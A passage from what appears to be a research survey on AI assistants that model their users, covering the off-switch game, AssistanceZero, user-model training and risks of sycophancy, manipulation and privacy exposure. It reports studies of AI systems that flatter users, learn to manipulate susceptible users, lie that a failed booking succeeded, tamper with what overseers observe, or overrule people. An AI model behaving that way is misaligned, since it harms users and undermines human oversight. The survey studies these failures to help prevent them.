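3. It estimates how much better its eventual action would be with that answer, subtracts the cost of asking, and compares the result with the value of acting now, including the value of any correction that might follow.

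The value of information is how much the answer to a question improves the action, which differs from how much uncertainty the answer removes. Asking which text editor the programmer uses might tell the assistant something it knew nothing about without changing what it should do about the package.

On a test of household tasks in which each user has unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of them. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased the reasoning effort of ordinary reasoning models, the models asked fewer questions, so more reasoning is no substitute for explicitly comparing the drawbacks of acting, asking and doing nothing. Language models simulated the users in these tests. The researchers gave the assistant a different model of the user from the one that ran the simulation,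 which is a useful precaution, but both may still differ from people in the same ways.

The assistant also has to estimate how much a question will bother the user, since users rarely say. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants with two kinds of simulated user. A patient user answers a fixed number of questions. With an impatient user, the assistant is rewarded for what it finds out before an unknown time limit, which might teach it to ask its most valuable question first.

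### Assistance games

The calculations above treat one decision at a time. An assistance game describes a whole interaction in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it by the following parts:

- two players, the human H and the assistant R, each with a set of possible actions;
- a set of states *s*, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
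- a hidden goal θ, which a random draw fixes at the start along with the first state;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both players receive and which depends on the goal;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The human sees the state and the goal. The assistant sees the state and everything that both players have done so far, but not the goal. Together they try to maximise

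J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

where the sum runs over the steps *t* of the game and E is the average over goals and chance events. The assistant can help only by working out what θ is, so it has a reason to watch the human closely, and to ask if asking is among its actions.

Once a designer fixes a model of how the human behaves, the game becomes a planning problem for the assistant alone, in which θ is hidden. The solution then depends on that model. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the assistant learns from an action depends on everything assumed about the human's behavior, including what the human would have done with a different goal. In the programmer's case, the wrong figure of 0.02 was about people with the other belief, but it still changed what the assistant concluded about the programmer.

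Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove an incentive to deceive. Developers usually train assistants on people's ratings, which an assistant can raise by fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the human's real goal. The argument is weaker when the human can't see everything. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites a proof that the assistant can then have a reason to tamper with what the human observes.

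The definition also fits real requests imperfectly. It assumes that the human knows the goal from the start, but the drug designers discover what they need by looking at molecules. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that existing versions can't represent the open-ended and changing preferences that people bring to language-model assistants, and it extends the definition to allow for them. The standard game also assumes that the human chooses actions based on the actual state, but the programmer acts on a false belief about it. A designer has to build such beliefs into the model of the human's behaviour or use a version of the game in which the players see different things.

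### Why uncertainty is a reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a very small assistance game to ask when a robot would let a human stop it. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait while the human either approves it or switches the robot off. If the human approves exactly when U is positive, the robot's incentive to wait is

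Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) )

The first term is the expected good that the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the expected harm that the human would prevent. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. The robot infers that a human who stops it must have a good reason.

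With the programmer's numbers, waiting for approval is worth 0.5625 × 10 = 5.625 and acting is worth 1.25, so the incentive to wait is 4.375. Under the wrong user model, the incentive falls to about 0.72. The off-switch game assumes that waiting has no downside, but real users have to read each request and answer it. An assistant with the wrong model would stop waiting once it valued that effort at more than about 0.72.

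The robot has no incentive to let the human switch it off if it is certain about U, the action's value to the human. It then has nothing to learn from the human, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than deciding for itself. The incentive can also disappear when the robot is uncertain but the human errs often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

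If gains and losses are equal and the human is equally likely to err on good and bad proposals, an assistant that expects its proposal to be good should wait only when the human's chance of error is below its own chance of being wrong. For the programmer's assistant, that limit is 44% under the correct user model and 7% under the wrong one, so the wrong model makes it overconfident enough to overrule a person it knows to be right 90% of the time.

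According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot can also be too unsure of what the human wants, in which case it will keep deferring and be too inefficient to be useful.

People with false beliefs are a hard case for the argument, because their errors aren't random. A programmer who is convinced that the package is missing may refuse the assistant's proposal to switch environments, even though switching would get the program running. The refusal comes from the false belief, so an assistant that treats it as a preference will misjudge what the programmer wants. Switching anyway would still be reckless, since the programmer may have a reason the assistant can't see for using the current environment. The assistant should show where it found the package and which environment is active, and only then ask for approval.

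*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that an AI system always has an incentive to defer to a human who knows everything it knows, and has none if it knows everything the human knows. In some cases between these extremes, telling the human more gives the system a reason to defer less. A designer who adds explanations should therefore still require human approval.

### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games with only a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400 possible goals in Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. Each goal is a house that a person has to build in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The person can see the design as a transparent overlay. The assistant moves around the same grid and can place or break blocks, but it can't see the design.

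A correct placement or removal earns both players 1 point, and an incorrect one loses them 1. Ignoring later effects, the assistant should follow Horvitz's rule and place a block whenever it is more than 50% sure the block is correct, but that probability is hard to estimate. The researchers first tried PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error. Most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing.

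Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by simulating many possible continuations of a game. AlphaZero can run these simulations because it is given the rules and the scoring, but an assistant has to predict the score, which depends on the hidden house, and what the person will do next. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both from the history so far, along with promising actions and how well the game is likely to go. During the search, it samples the person's next move from these predictions and averages the score over the houses that still seem possible.

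The researchers also built assistants the way developers build commercial ones. They trained a network to predict a builder's next action without seeing the design, much as a coding assistant completes a line. They then fine-tuned it to imitate an experienced player who had helped people build. The table shows results with simulated builders on houses that were not in the training data.

| Simulated builder | Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Builder's actions |
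|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people | None | – | 200 |
| Imitates people | PPO, standard | 0.0% | 203 |
| Imitates people | PPO, best version | 7.2% | 191 |
| Imitates people | AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 |
| Imitates people and plans | None | – | 245 |
| Imitates people and plans | Predicts the next action | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitates people and plans | Fine-tuned on a human helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| Imitates people and plans | AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

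The best version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may earn more reward by preventing the person from building.

Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. AssistanceZero's ability to learn from corrections impressed them most. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the others without the person having to explain the mistake.

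### Which model of people makes the best assistant

To train an assistant like this, researchers need a simulated person for it to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two were near-rational builders trained to maximise their score, one with PPO (with some randomness, to approximate noisily rational choice) and one with AlphaZero. Three imitated recordings of real people, and three combined imitation with planning. In each group of three, one model used recordings of people building alone, one used recordings of people building with a human helper, and one used both. The recordings came from only 18 games by five people. The table compares the near-rational models with the two that used every recording.

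| Model of the builder | Error in predicting real people's actions | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-rational (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Near-rational (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The error is the cross entropy, which measures how surprising people's actions are under the model, so lower is better. Imitation predicted single actions best, but small mistakes accumulated and the simulated builder fell behind real people. Adding planning brought its speed close to theirs, with little loss of accuracy. Centaur had a similar weakness, as it was better at predicting people's next choices than at simulating people.

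The researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with near-rational builders did worst, and those trained with builders that imitate and plan did best. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that modelling people as rational or noisily rational is a mistake.

This agrees with the programmer's case, where too much faith in people's consistency made the assistant overconfident, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Six of the eight test partners learned from the same few recordings, so assistants that had practised with one of those six met familiar behaviour in most of their tests. The near-rational builders also finish about 80% of the house in three minutes, which leaves an assistant little chance to practise helping. Only the assistant trained with the last model in the table was used in the study with people.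 It is reasonable to guess that the others would have helped real builders less, but the experiment did not test this.

Some findings should carry over to other tasks. An assistant can plan despite an enormous number of possible goals, which had seemed a serious obstacle to using assistance games. A model of people learned from very few recordings can also be useful.

The Minecraft task leaves out most of what makes the programmer's request difficult. The players can't talk, so AssistanceZero can act or do nothing, but it can't ask. A wrong block lowers the score by one point, and either player can remove it with one action, whereas a deleted file may be impossible to recover. The builder sees both the design and the grid correctly, so the assistant never faces a request based on a false belief. The score also measures progress exactly, while a programmer's goal is seldom specified exactly.

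Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to language models, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the assistant has completed the task. For coding, the goal could be to pass a set of tests, some hidden from the simulated user to give the assistant a reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed. The simulated user's behavior would matter as much as the simulated builder's did. If the simulated user always answered questions promptly and accurately, the assistant would learn to rely on answers that real people don't give.

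## Building a model of the user into a language-model assistant

A language-model assistant normally has no separate part that keeps track of its user. What it infers about a person is spread across the numbers in its network, and most of it is lost when the conversation ends. Prompting the assistant to consider the user's beliefs helps, as the BASIS results showed, but doesn't create a lasting user model. Researchers have tried to build more durable models using training data, running estimates of the user's state, and written records that the user can correct.

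### Learning from a teacher that sees more

Ordinary conversations are poor training data for this purpose because they don't record what the user was thinking. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, get around this by inventing the users. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, plays both sides of each conversation:

1. It updates a written description of the simulated user's state, which covers lasting things such as goals, beliefs and values, and passing ones such as mood.
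2. It writes the user's next message to fit this description.
3. It plays the "Oracle", an assistant that reads the same description before it replies.

A student model then learns to produce the Oracle's replies from the conversation and the user's profile. It is not given the description of the user's state, so it has to learn which reply fits which clues in the conversation.

The training set has 3,312 of these dialogue examples and 4,932 questions and answers about the simulated users. Wang and colleagues trained three small models on it. The table shows the models' percentage scores before and after training. PrefEval tests whether a reply respects a preference that came up earlier in the conversation. In PersonaMem-v2, the model must pick the reply that suits preferences the user only implied. In BigToM, the model must predict what a character in a story will believe or do, and it scores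 only if it is right both when the character is well informed and when the character is mistaken.

| Student | PrefEval, writing replies | PersonaMem-v2, choosing replies | BigToM, beliefs | BigToM, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.4 → 56.8 | 32.0 → 42.0 | 31.0 → 44.0 | 23.5 → 31.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 → 65.4 | 23.9 → 37.5 | 18.5 → 43.3 | 39.5 → 57.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 52.5 → 79.1 | 30.1 → 40.3 | 30.2 → 22.0 | 59.2 → 52.2 |

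On Qwen2.5-7B, the best competing method scored 43.6 on PrefEval. Mem0, which stores notes from past conversations, came within about two points of the student on PersonaMem-v2. GPT-5-mini, which did not have this training, beat the student on both tests (90.8 and 49.2). OLMo got better at following users' preferences but worse at predicting beliefs, so an assistant can become more personalized without understanding people better.

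The experiments don't show that the Oracle's access to the hidden state caused the gains. Testing that would require training a second student on the same conversations, with replies from a teacher that lacked this access, and Wang and colleagues report no such comparison. They did train Llama on each half of the data separately. The dialogues alone raised its average on the belief and action tests by 5.8 points and the questions and answers alone raised it by 11.8, so practice at answering questions may explain much of the improvement.

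In one published example, a bar owner asks how to get back in touch with a sister, and the Oracle suggests bringing her a slice of meatloaf, a dish mentioned in the owner's profile. The student is also given the profile, so this example teaches it to reuse the profile rather than infer anything unspoken.

In theory, the training has another weakness. For any conversation, the best possible student would reproduce the Oracle's replies in proportion to how often they occurred across all the hidden states that fit that conversation. Suppose the Oracle always gives the explanation that fits the programmer's belief. When the programmer has just cleared the package cache, 56% of the Oracle's replies say that the copy is intact and 44% say that the package is installed. A student that samples its replies in these proportions gives the explanation that fits the programmer's belief only 51% of the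 time. With the payoffs used earlier, its reply is worth about 0.16 on average, compared with 1.25 for always giving the more likely explanation and 9 for asking.

The Oracle can already see what the user believes, so it has little reason to ask. The student therefore gets few examples of asking, although it needs to ask more than the Oracle does. None of the benchmarks counts questions, so nobody knows how much this matters in practice.

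Human annotators passed 98% of the 1,240 training conversations they checked, but no real user has tried the trained student models. Wang and colleagues say that long-term studies with consenting users are needed before drawing any conclusion about usefulness. The method is attractive because everything happens in training, so it adds no work when the assistant is running.

### Keeping a running estimate

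*Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes PUMA, an assistant that makes an explicit estimate of the user's state and revises it after every message. The researchers tested PUMA on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. The user's state is one of three stages: not considering a change, considering one, or preparing for one.

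In theory, PUMA needs two sets of probabilities. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state of the user, given the current state and the assistant's reply. An observation model gives the probability of each message, given the user's state. With these, the assistant can apply Bayes' rule as in the missing-package case, except that the user's state may change between messages, partly because of what the assistant said.

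To choose a type of reply *a*, PUMA looks for the lowest value of

G(a) = E[ H(next state, after hearing the user's answer) ] + E[ −log p_pref(the user's answer) ]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the first term is the assistant's expected remaining uncertainty about the user. In the second term, p_pref is high for answers the designer wants, such as talk of making a change, so unwanted answers add to the total. The software weights the terms 0.4 and 0.6.

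PUMA looks only one message ahead, but the benefit of a question usually comes later. The uncertainty term makes up for this by adding value to questions directly. But it also rewards learning the user's state when that knowledge wouldn't change the reply. REVOIR avoids this problem by calculating the value of information.

A shortcut in the derivation causes a subtler problem. The full formula compares the assistant's expected uncertainty about the user's next state before and after it hears the answer, so that only learning counts. Luo and colleagues drop the "before" term because they expect it to vary very little between replies. Suppose one possible reply is a question. Beforehand, the user's next state is equally likely to be either of two (1 bit of uncertainty), and the answer leaves the assistant 90% sure of it (0.47 bits). Another reply pushes the user so hard that the assistant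 is 95% sure of the next state in advance (0.29 bits) and learns nothing from the answer. The full formula scores the question higher because it removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty, while the shortened one scores the push higher because less uncertainty remains afterwards. An assistant can therefore make its user more predictable without understanding them any better, which is one way a user model could lead to manipulation.

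In tests with simulated clients who were not thinking about changing at the start, 75.9% reached the preparing stage with PUMA, compared with 52.0% for the best competing method on the same language model. Removing any one of the earlier estimate, the predictions or the formula reduced PUMA's figure to 62.1%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 29 clients, in which case the difference between 75.9% and 62.1% would be four clients. The simulated clients also moved through the same three stages that PUMA assumes, and they became readier to change when the counsellor raised topics from a list in their profile, but real clients may do neither. A language model that judged the replies rated PUMA above human counsellors, 4.37 to 3.85 out of 5, which is a reason to be cautious about its ratings.

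PUMA identified the user's current stage correctly in 68.9% of 427 annotated turns. A single long prompt reached 66.7%, so most of that accuracy doesn't require PUMA. On a second dataset, PUMA had a clearer advantage in predicting the next stage, at 53.2% against 43.0% for the best long prompt.

The equations describe a formal model, but Luo and colleagues built PUMA using fixed language-model prompts in place of the probabilities. *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013) describes an older spoken-dialogue program that stores a probability for each thing the user might intend. Its user goal model gives the chance that the intention changes, and its user action model gives the chance of each kind of utterance under each intention. Anyone with these numbers can recompute the program's probabilities after any conversation, whereas doing the same for PUMA requires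 running the language model again. However, the older approach requires a designer to decide in advance which intentions are possible.

### A record the user can correct

Molinaro and colleagues propose that the assistant keep the user's goals in a graph that both can read and edit. Each goal has answers to seven questions: what outcome the user wants, who is responsible, who else it involves, when and where the work happens, why the goal matters, and how the user is pursuing it. The answer to "why" links a goal to broader goals, and the answer to "how" links it to narrower ones. The graph also shows whether the user stated each goal or the assistant proposed it, whether it is still active, and how it has changed.

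In the programmer's graph, "reinstall the package" would be an answer to "how" under "get the program running", which serves "finish the analysis". The assistant could then see that reinstalling is a method, and therefore open to question. But none of the seven questions covers what the user believes about the situation, so the graph would need another entry for the belief that the package is missing.

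Molinaro and colleagues want the assistant to suggest goals and the user to endorse them. They cite research in which people left out objectives that they later recognised as important, so a system that only writes down what users say will miss some. They also cite a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-generated ones, even though the generated goals were equally relevant and better worded. The main drawback is the time this takes from users, who would soon find it a burden to approve every change. Molinaro and colleagues have not tested a working system, and they acknowledge that an accurate record of the user's goals can't guarantee that the assistant will act on it.

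### Asking people what they were thinking

A language model invents the thoughts of simulated users. To collect real people's thoughts, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, had 25 pairs of people do the Map Task, in which a Guide describes a route and a Follower draws it on a map that doesn't show it. Participants reported their thoughts at three points during the task. Afterwards they reviewed their actions one by one, with screenshots and their earlier reports as reminders. For each of 2,987 actions, they recorded how clear the team's goal was, what their partner seemed to be thinking, and what they were doing and why.

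Six language models then tried to predict these answers. They did fairly well on Followers, whose thinking depends heavily on instructions they have just received. On the Guides' own reasoning, each model chose the right label only 23% to 33% of the time. A program that always chose the most common of the six labels might well have done better, since that label made up about 41% of Guides' and Followers' combined answers in an average test session.

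Giving the models Followers' own annotations of what they had been thinking also helped only slightly. GPT-5.5's accuracy at predicting the type of a Follower's next action rose from 56% to 58% when the Guide could see the drawing and from 59% to 61% when the Guide couldn't. When the Guide could see the drawing, the annotations made GPT-5.5's predictions of what the Follower would write less similar to the real messages. The labels are broad ("executing agreed plan", for example), so a more detailed account of someone's beliefs might be more useful. Still, these results suggest that even an accurate user model may add little to what the conversation already shows.

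The annotations may be more valuable as training data. After training on them, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B predicted Followers' reasoning better than GPT-5.5 did (65% and 70% in the two conditions, against 60% and 59%). A larger Qwen model with the same training reached 54% in both. Chen and colleagues tested only prediction, so it remains unclear whether a model trained this way would help anyone. Collecting the data is also slow, and people who explain their actions afterwards may give reasons they didn't have at the time.

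### Keeping the model current

A model of the user may become outdated within a couple of months. Collins, Wong and colleagues argue in *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines* that existing formal models of other minds don't explain how people cope with long collaborations, in which anything might come up and there is too little time and memory to consider everything. They cite work suggesting that people construct small theories of a partner, with just enough detail for the situation, and keep revising them. An assistant could similarly retrieve only the few entries in its user model that matter for the current request.

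Mirsky and colleagues say that a useful model has to distinguish whose belief it represents, what supports it and whether it is still current, and must represent uncertainty as well. They suggest that a language model propose interpretations while a separate, explicit record keeps the evidence and history. An entry for the programmer might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Whose belief | The programmer's |
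| Content | The installed copy of the package is damaged |
| Source | The assistant's inference; the programmer hasn't confirmed it |
| Evidence | The programmer cleared the package cache on 3 March |
| Probability | 0.56 |
| What the assistant found | The copy is intact; the wrong environment is active |
| Review when | The program runs, or the programmer says something that conflicts with the entry |

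Without the source field, an assistant that saves "the user thinks the copy is damaged" may read the note a week later as a fact and draw further conclusions from it. These conclusions then seem to support one another, though they all rest on the same piece of evidence, one cleared cache.

Some entries should expire after a specific event. The belief about the damaged copy should be removed once the programmer accepts the explanation, and a goal with a deadline should be reviewed once the deadline passes. Other entries become less certain over time, and the assistant can calculate how fast using a transition model like the one in PUMA's equations. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the programmer doesn't know about environments, and that each week 10% of people who don't know about them learn and 2% of those who know forget (both rates are invented). After eight weeks without new evidence,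 the probability falls to 45%. The assistant should then check what the programmer knows before explaining environments from scratch.

The stored probabilities need checking too. Mirsky and colleagues note that expressing confidence is different from being able to tell one's own correct judgements from mistakes. A team could collect the entries that users have confirmed or rejected and see whether about 80% of those marked 0.8 were right. Users won't review a random selection, so the team should ask them about some entries chosen at random.

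Words also change meaning. Collins, Wong and colleagues observe that close collaborators develop their own vocabulary, while most formal models of communication assume a fixed set of phrases. If the programmer starts calling one environment "the old one" and later creates a third environment, the assistant needs to track when the programmer began using the phrase and what it referred to then.

### Whether anyone can see a misreading

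An assistant might think the programmer suspects a damaged copy of the package when the programmer thinks the package is missing. This mistake is much easier to detect with some approaches than with others.

| Approach | What the user can see | What an auditor can see | Formal model in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained on simulated users | Only the replies | Error rates on test users whose state is on record, but not the assistant's reading of a particular person | No; it imitates the replies of a teacher that had a description of the user |
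| PUMA | The estimated stage, if the designer displays it | The estimate at each turn, but no error that lies outside the three stages | The equations are; the software imitates them with prompts |
| Graph of goals | Every entry, with its source | Every entry and every past change | Not by itself; a program can check it for gaps and conflicts but can't predict behaviour from it |
| Model trained on people's annotations | Its guess about their thinking, if the designer displays it | How often its guesses match what people reported | No; it learns patterns in the reports |
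| Dialogue program of 2013 | The probability of each intention, if the designer displays it | The probabilities and the calculation behind them | Yes |

A record that the user can read is most likely to expose a misreading, since the programmer would know at once that they had never suspected a damaged copy. But the programmer doesn't know that the package is installed, so the record must keep what the user believes separate from what the assistant has checked. If it showed only "package missing", the programmer would agree, and their agreement would seem to confirm that the package was missing.

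Feeling understood is a poor substitute for a record. Chen and colleagues studied 25 pairs, and in 13 of them the Guide could watch the Follower draw. These 13 pairs more often reported that they understood each other, but their routes were no more accurate than those of the other 12 (65% against 67%).

Even a visible record is misleading if the assistant doesn't use it properly, as happened with Qwen3-8B in the database example. PUMA's reply generator receives the whole latest message as well as the estimated stage, so it could also ignore the estimate. An auditor can test for this by changing one entry and running the same request again. For example, changing "doesn't know about environments" to "knows about environments" should make the explanation shorter. If no edit to the record ever changes a reply, the assistant in practice still has no user model, however detailed the record looks.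 The auditor should also edit an entry unrelated to the request, because a change in the reply would show that the assistant is using irrelevant information.

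## Preventing a model of the user from being used against the user

If an assistant correctly infers that the programmer suspects a damaged copy of the package, it can explain that the copy is intact. It can also infer what the programmer would like to hear. A more accurate user model makes it easier to predict which reply will help, but also which will please or persuade. These inferences can also harm the user if someone else reads them.

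### Flattery

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance, so agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether models agree more with people they know something about. They collected two weeks of ordinary conversations between 38 US college students and GPT 4.1 Mini. Then they asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by the forum's members. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The memory profiles in the table are descriptions of each student that a language model extracted from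 the conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

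Some of the increase in sycophancy has little to do with the user. Unrelated conversations of similar length also made three of the models more sycophantic, by 5 to 15 points. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and that instruction may have mattered more than the profiles' content. How accurately a model understood the user's personality made no significant difference.

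Accuracy did matter when the models explained political topics. Jain and colleagues had the students rate how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access to the conversations made no significant difference by itself, but explanations matched more closely when the model had inferred the student's views more accurately. This is fairly direct evidence that a better user model can produce more mirroring, though it covers only two models.

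Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with 14 models and 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular invented person. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Using a different person's profile had little effect.

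By contrast, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only 5.5% of sycophantic cases were specific to a few profiles, and that most occurred with nearly any profile. The results may differ because Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to suit one person, so the matching profile made that person's claim look more reasonable. If so, an assistant that retrieves only relevant memories would still retrieve the most harmful ones.

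The way an assistant stores memories can also affect how often it adopts a user's mistakes. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, and later asked the model a related question. It measured how often a model that would otherwise have answered correctly chose the user's wrong answer instead. On moral dilemmas with a widely agreed answer, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had only the notes that the memory system Mem0 had extracted. On science and medical questions, the corresponding rates were 1.1% and 3.5%. The researchers found that such notes tend to keep the user's claims and lose the assistant's corrections.

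They tried three remedies with Mem0:

| What the assistant receives | Sycophancy, moral dilemmas | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Accuracy on a separate memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary notes | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Notes with a warning that they may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Notes that also draw on the assistant's replies | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| A summary of the conversation | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

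The summaries were about as compressed as the notes, so their advantage didn't come from extra length. But Bensal and colleagues expect the summaries to get worse as conversations accumulate, because nothing reconciles old ones with new information. Notes that drew on the assistant's replies often recorded the misconception and its correction together, as one contradictory opinion held by the user. The researchers recommend keeping the two apart, as the programmer's record does with its separate field for what the assistant found. This remedy is promising, but they did not test it.

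### Influence

Training a model on users' approval rewards it for treating some people worse than others. In an invented example, 98% of users approve of an honest reply 80% of the time and a flattering one 20% of the time. The other 2% approve of an honest reply 30% of the time and a flattering one 90% of the time.

| How the assistant behaves | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 79.0% |
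| Flatters everyone | 21.4% |
| Flatters only the susceptible 2% | 80.2% |

An assistant that can't tell its users apart does best by being honest. Once it can recognise the susceptible ones, flattering them pays.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to identify susceptible users and manipulate them. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on approval from simulated users. In one task, users described problems such as substance abuse to a therapy chatbot. Even when only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users while advising the others properly. The susceptible users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted without that hint. The model learned this without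 an explicit user model, so leaving one out does not protect users from such manipulation.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity could not distinguish this model from the original. Williams and colleagues then tried two countermeasures. Mixing in safety examples as up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harm but improved the test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better on some tasks. With this filtering, the model no longer lied that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool failed, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

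The experiment involved no real users, but the general problem has appeared in a released product. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of a sycophancy incident in April 2025 that led the company to roll back a version of GPT-4o. In three collections of human ratings they examined, the preferred reply was more agreeable only slightly more often than it was less agreeable. The gap ranged from 1.5 to 10.6 points and was often largest where agreement was appropriate. These results are reassuring about people on average, but they don't rule out a small group who reward flattery.

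A more suitable check is to send the trained model the same message from two users who differ in one trait, such as how dependent they seem, and compare the replies. Williams and colleagues used such pairs to illustrate the targeting. The tester has to guess which traits matter, so this check should supplement a review of conversations from training.

### Whether personal data makes AI more persuasive

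Two large experiments seem to disagree about how much an AI system gains from knowing whom it is trying to persuade.

| | *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) | Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 900 | 76,977 UK adults |
| Setting | A debate | A conversation about a political issue |
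| Personal data | Basic facts such as demographics | The person's opinion and reasons, plus nine demographic and political facts in two of three methods |
| Main comparison | GPT-4 with the data against a human opponent | AI with the data against AI without it |
| Result | 81.2% higher odds of moving towards the opponent's view (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%) | 0.43 points more opinion change on a 100-point scale (0.22 to 0.64) |

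The debate result combines the effect of the data with the effect of arguing against GPT-4 instead of a person. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that GPT-4 also did better than people when it didn't have the data, but not significantly (p = 0.31). The lack of significance doesn't prove that the data made the difference, because two effects of similar size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

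Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of personal data, so their result is the better guide. The effect never exceeded one point with any of their three methods. Telling the AI to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. The methods that made the AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate, so a developer worried about persuasion should consider those methods as well as personal data.

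However, conversations in these experiments averaged seven turns, and an AI without the data could learn about the person during them. The 0.43 points therefore measure what the data added to whatever people revealed themselves. The data also didn't include what a detailed user model would contain, such as what someone misunderstands or how carefully they check advice. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) suggests asking which kinds of personalisation work and how well, rather than whether it works at all. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still describes the evidence as mixed, and treats how persuasive an agent seems and how far it changes attitudes as separate outcomes. A user's own sense of having been influenced is therefore a poor safeguard.

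### Exposure

An entry such as "doesn't know about environments" helps the assistant choose an explanation, but a manager might read it as a judgement of the programmer's competence. An estimate of how often someone forgets things, like the one Zhu and colleagues inferred from moves in a maze, could look like health information.

AI models can guess sensitive information about users from ordinary conversations. Jain and colleagues reported that GPT 4.1 Mini described the political views of 71% of the students somewhat accurately from conversations that included many practical questions and requests for information. Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%.

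Molinaro and colleagues warn that their proposed record of goals would bring together scattered information about a person's work, which could enable excessive monitoring or invasive evaluation. An employer might also use the record to dictate which goals workers pursue. They propose limiting which colleagues, managers and AI systems can see each goal, and giving inferred goals a lower status than those the worker has endorsed. They have no data on how often such misuse happens or how well these measures work.

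A more readable record helps a programmer spot a misreading, but it is also easier for a manager to search. Access rules therefore matter more as the record becomes clearer.

### When the assistant can change what the user wants

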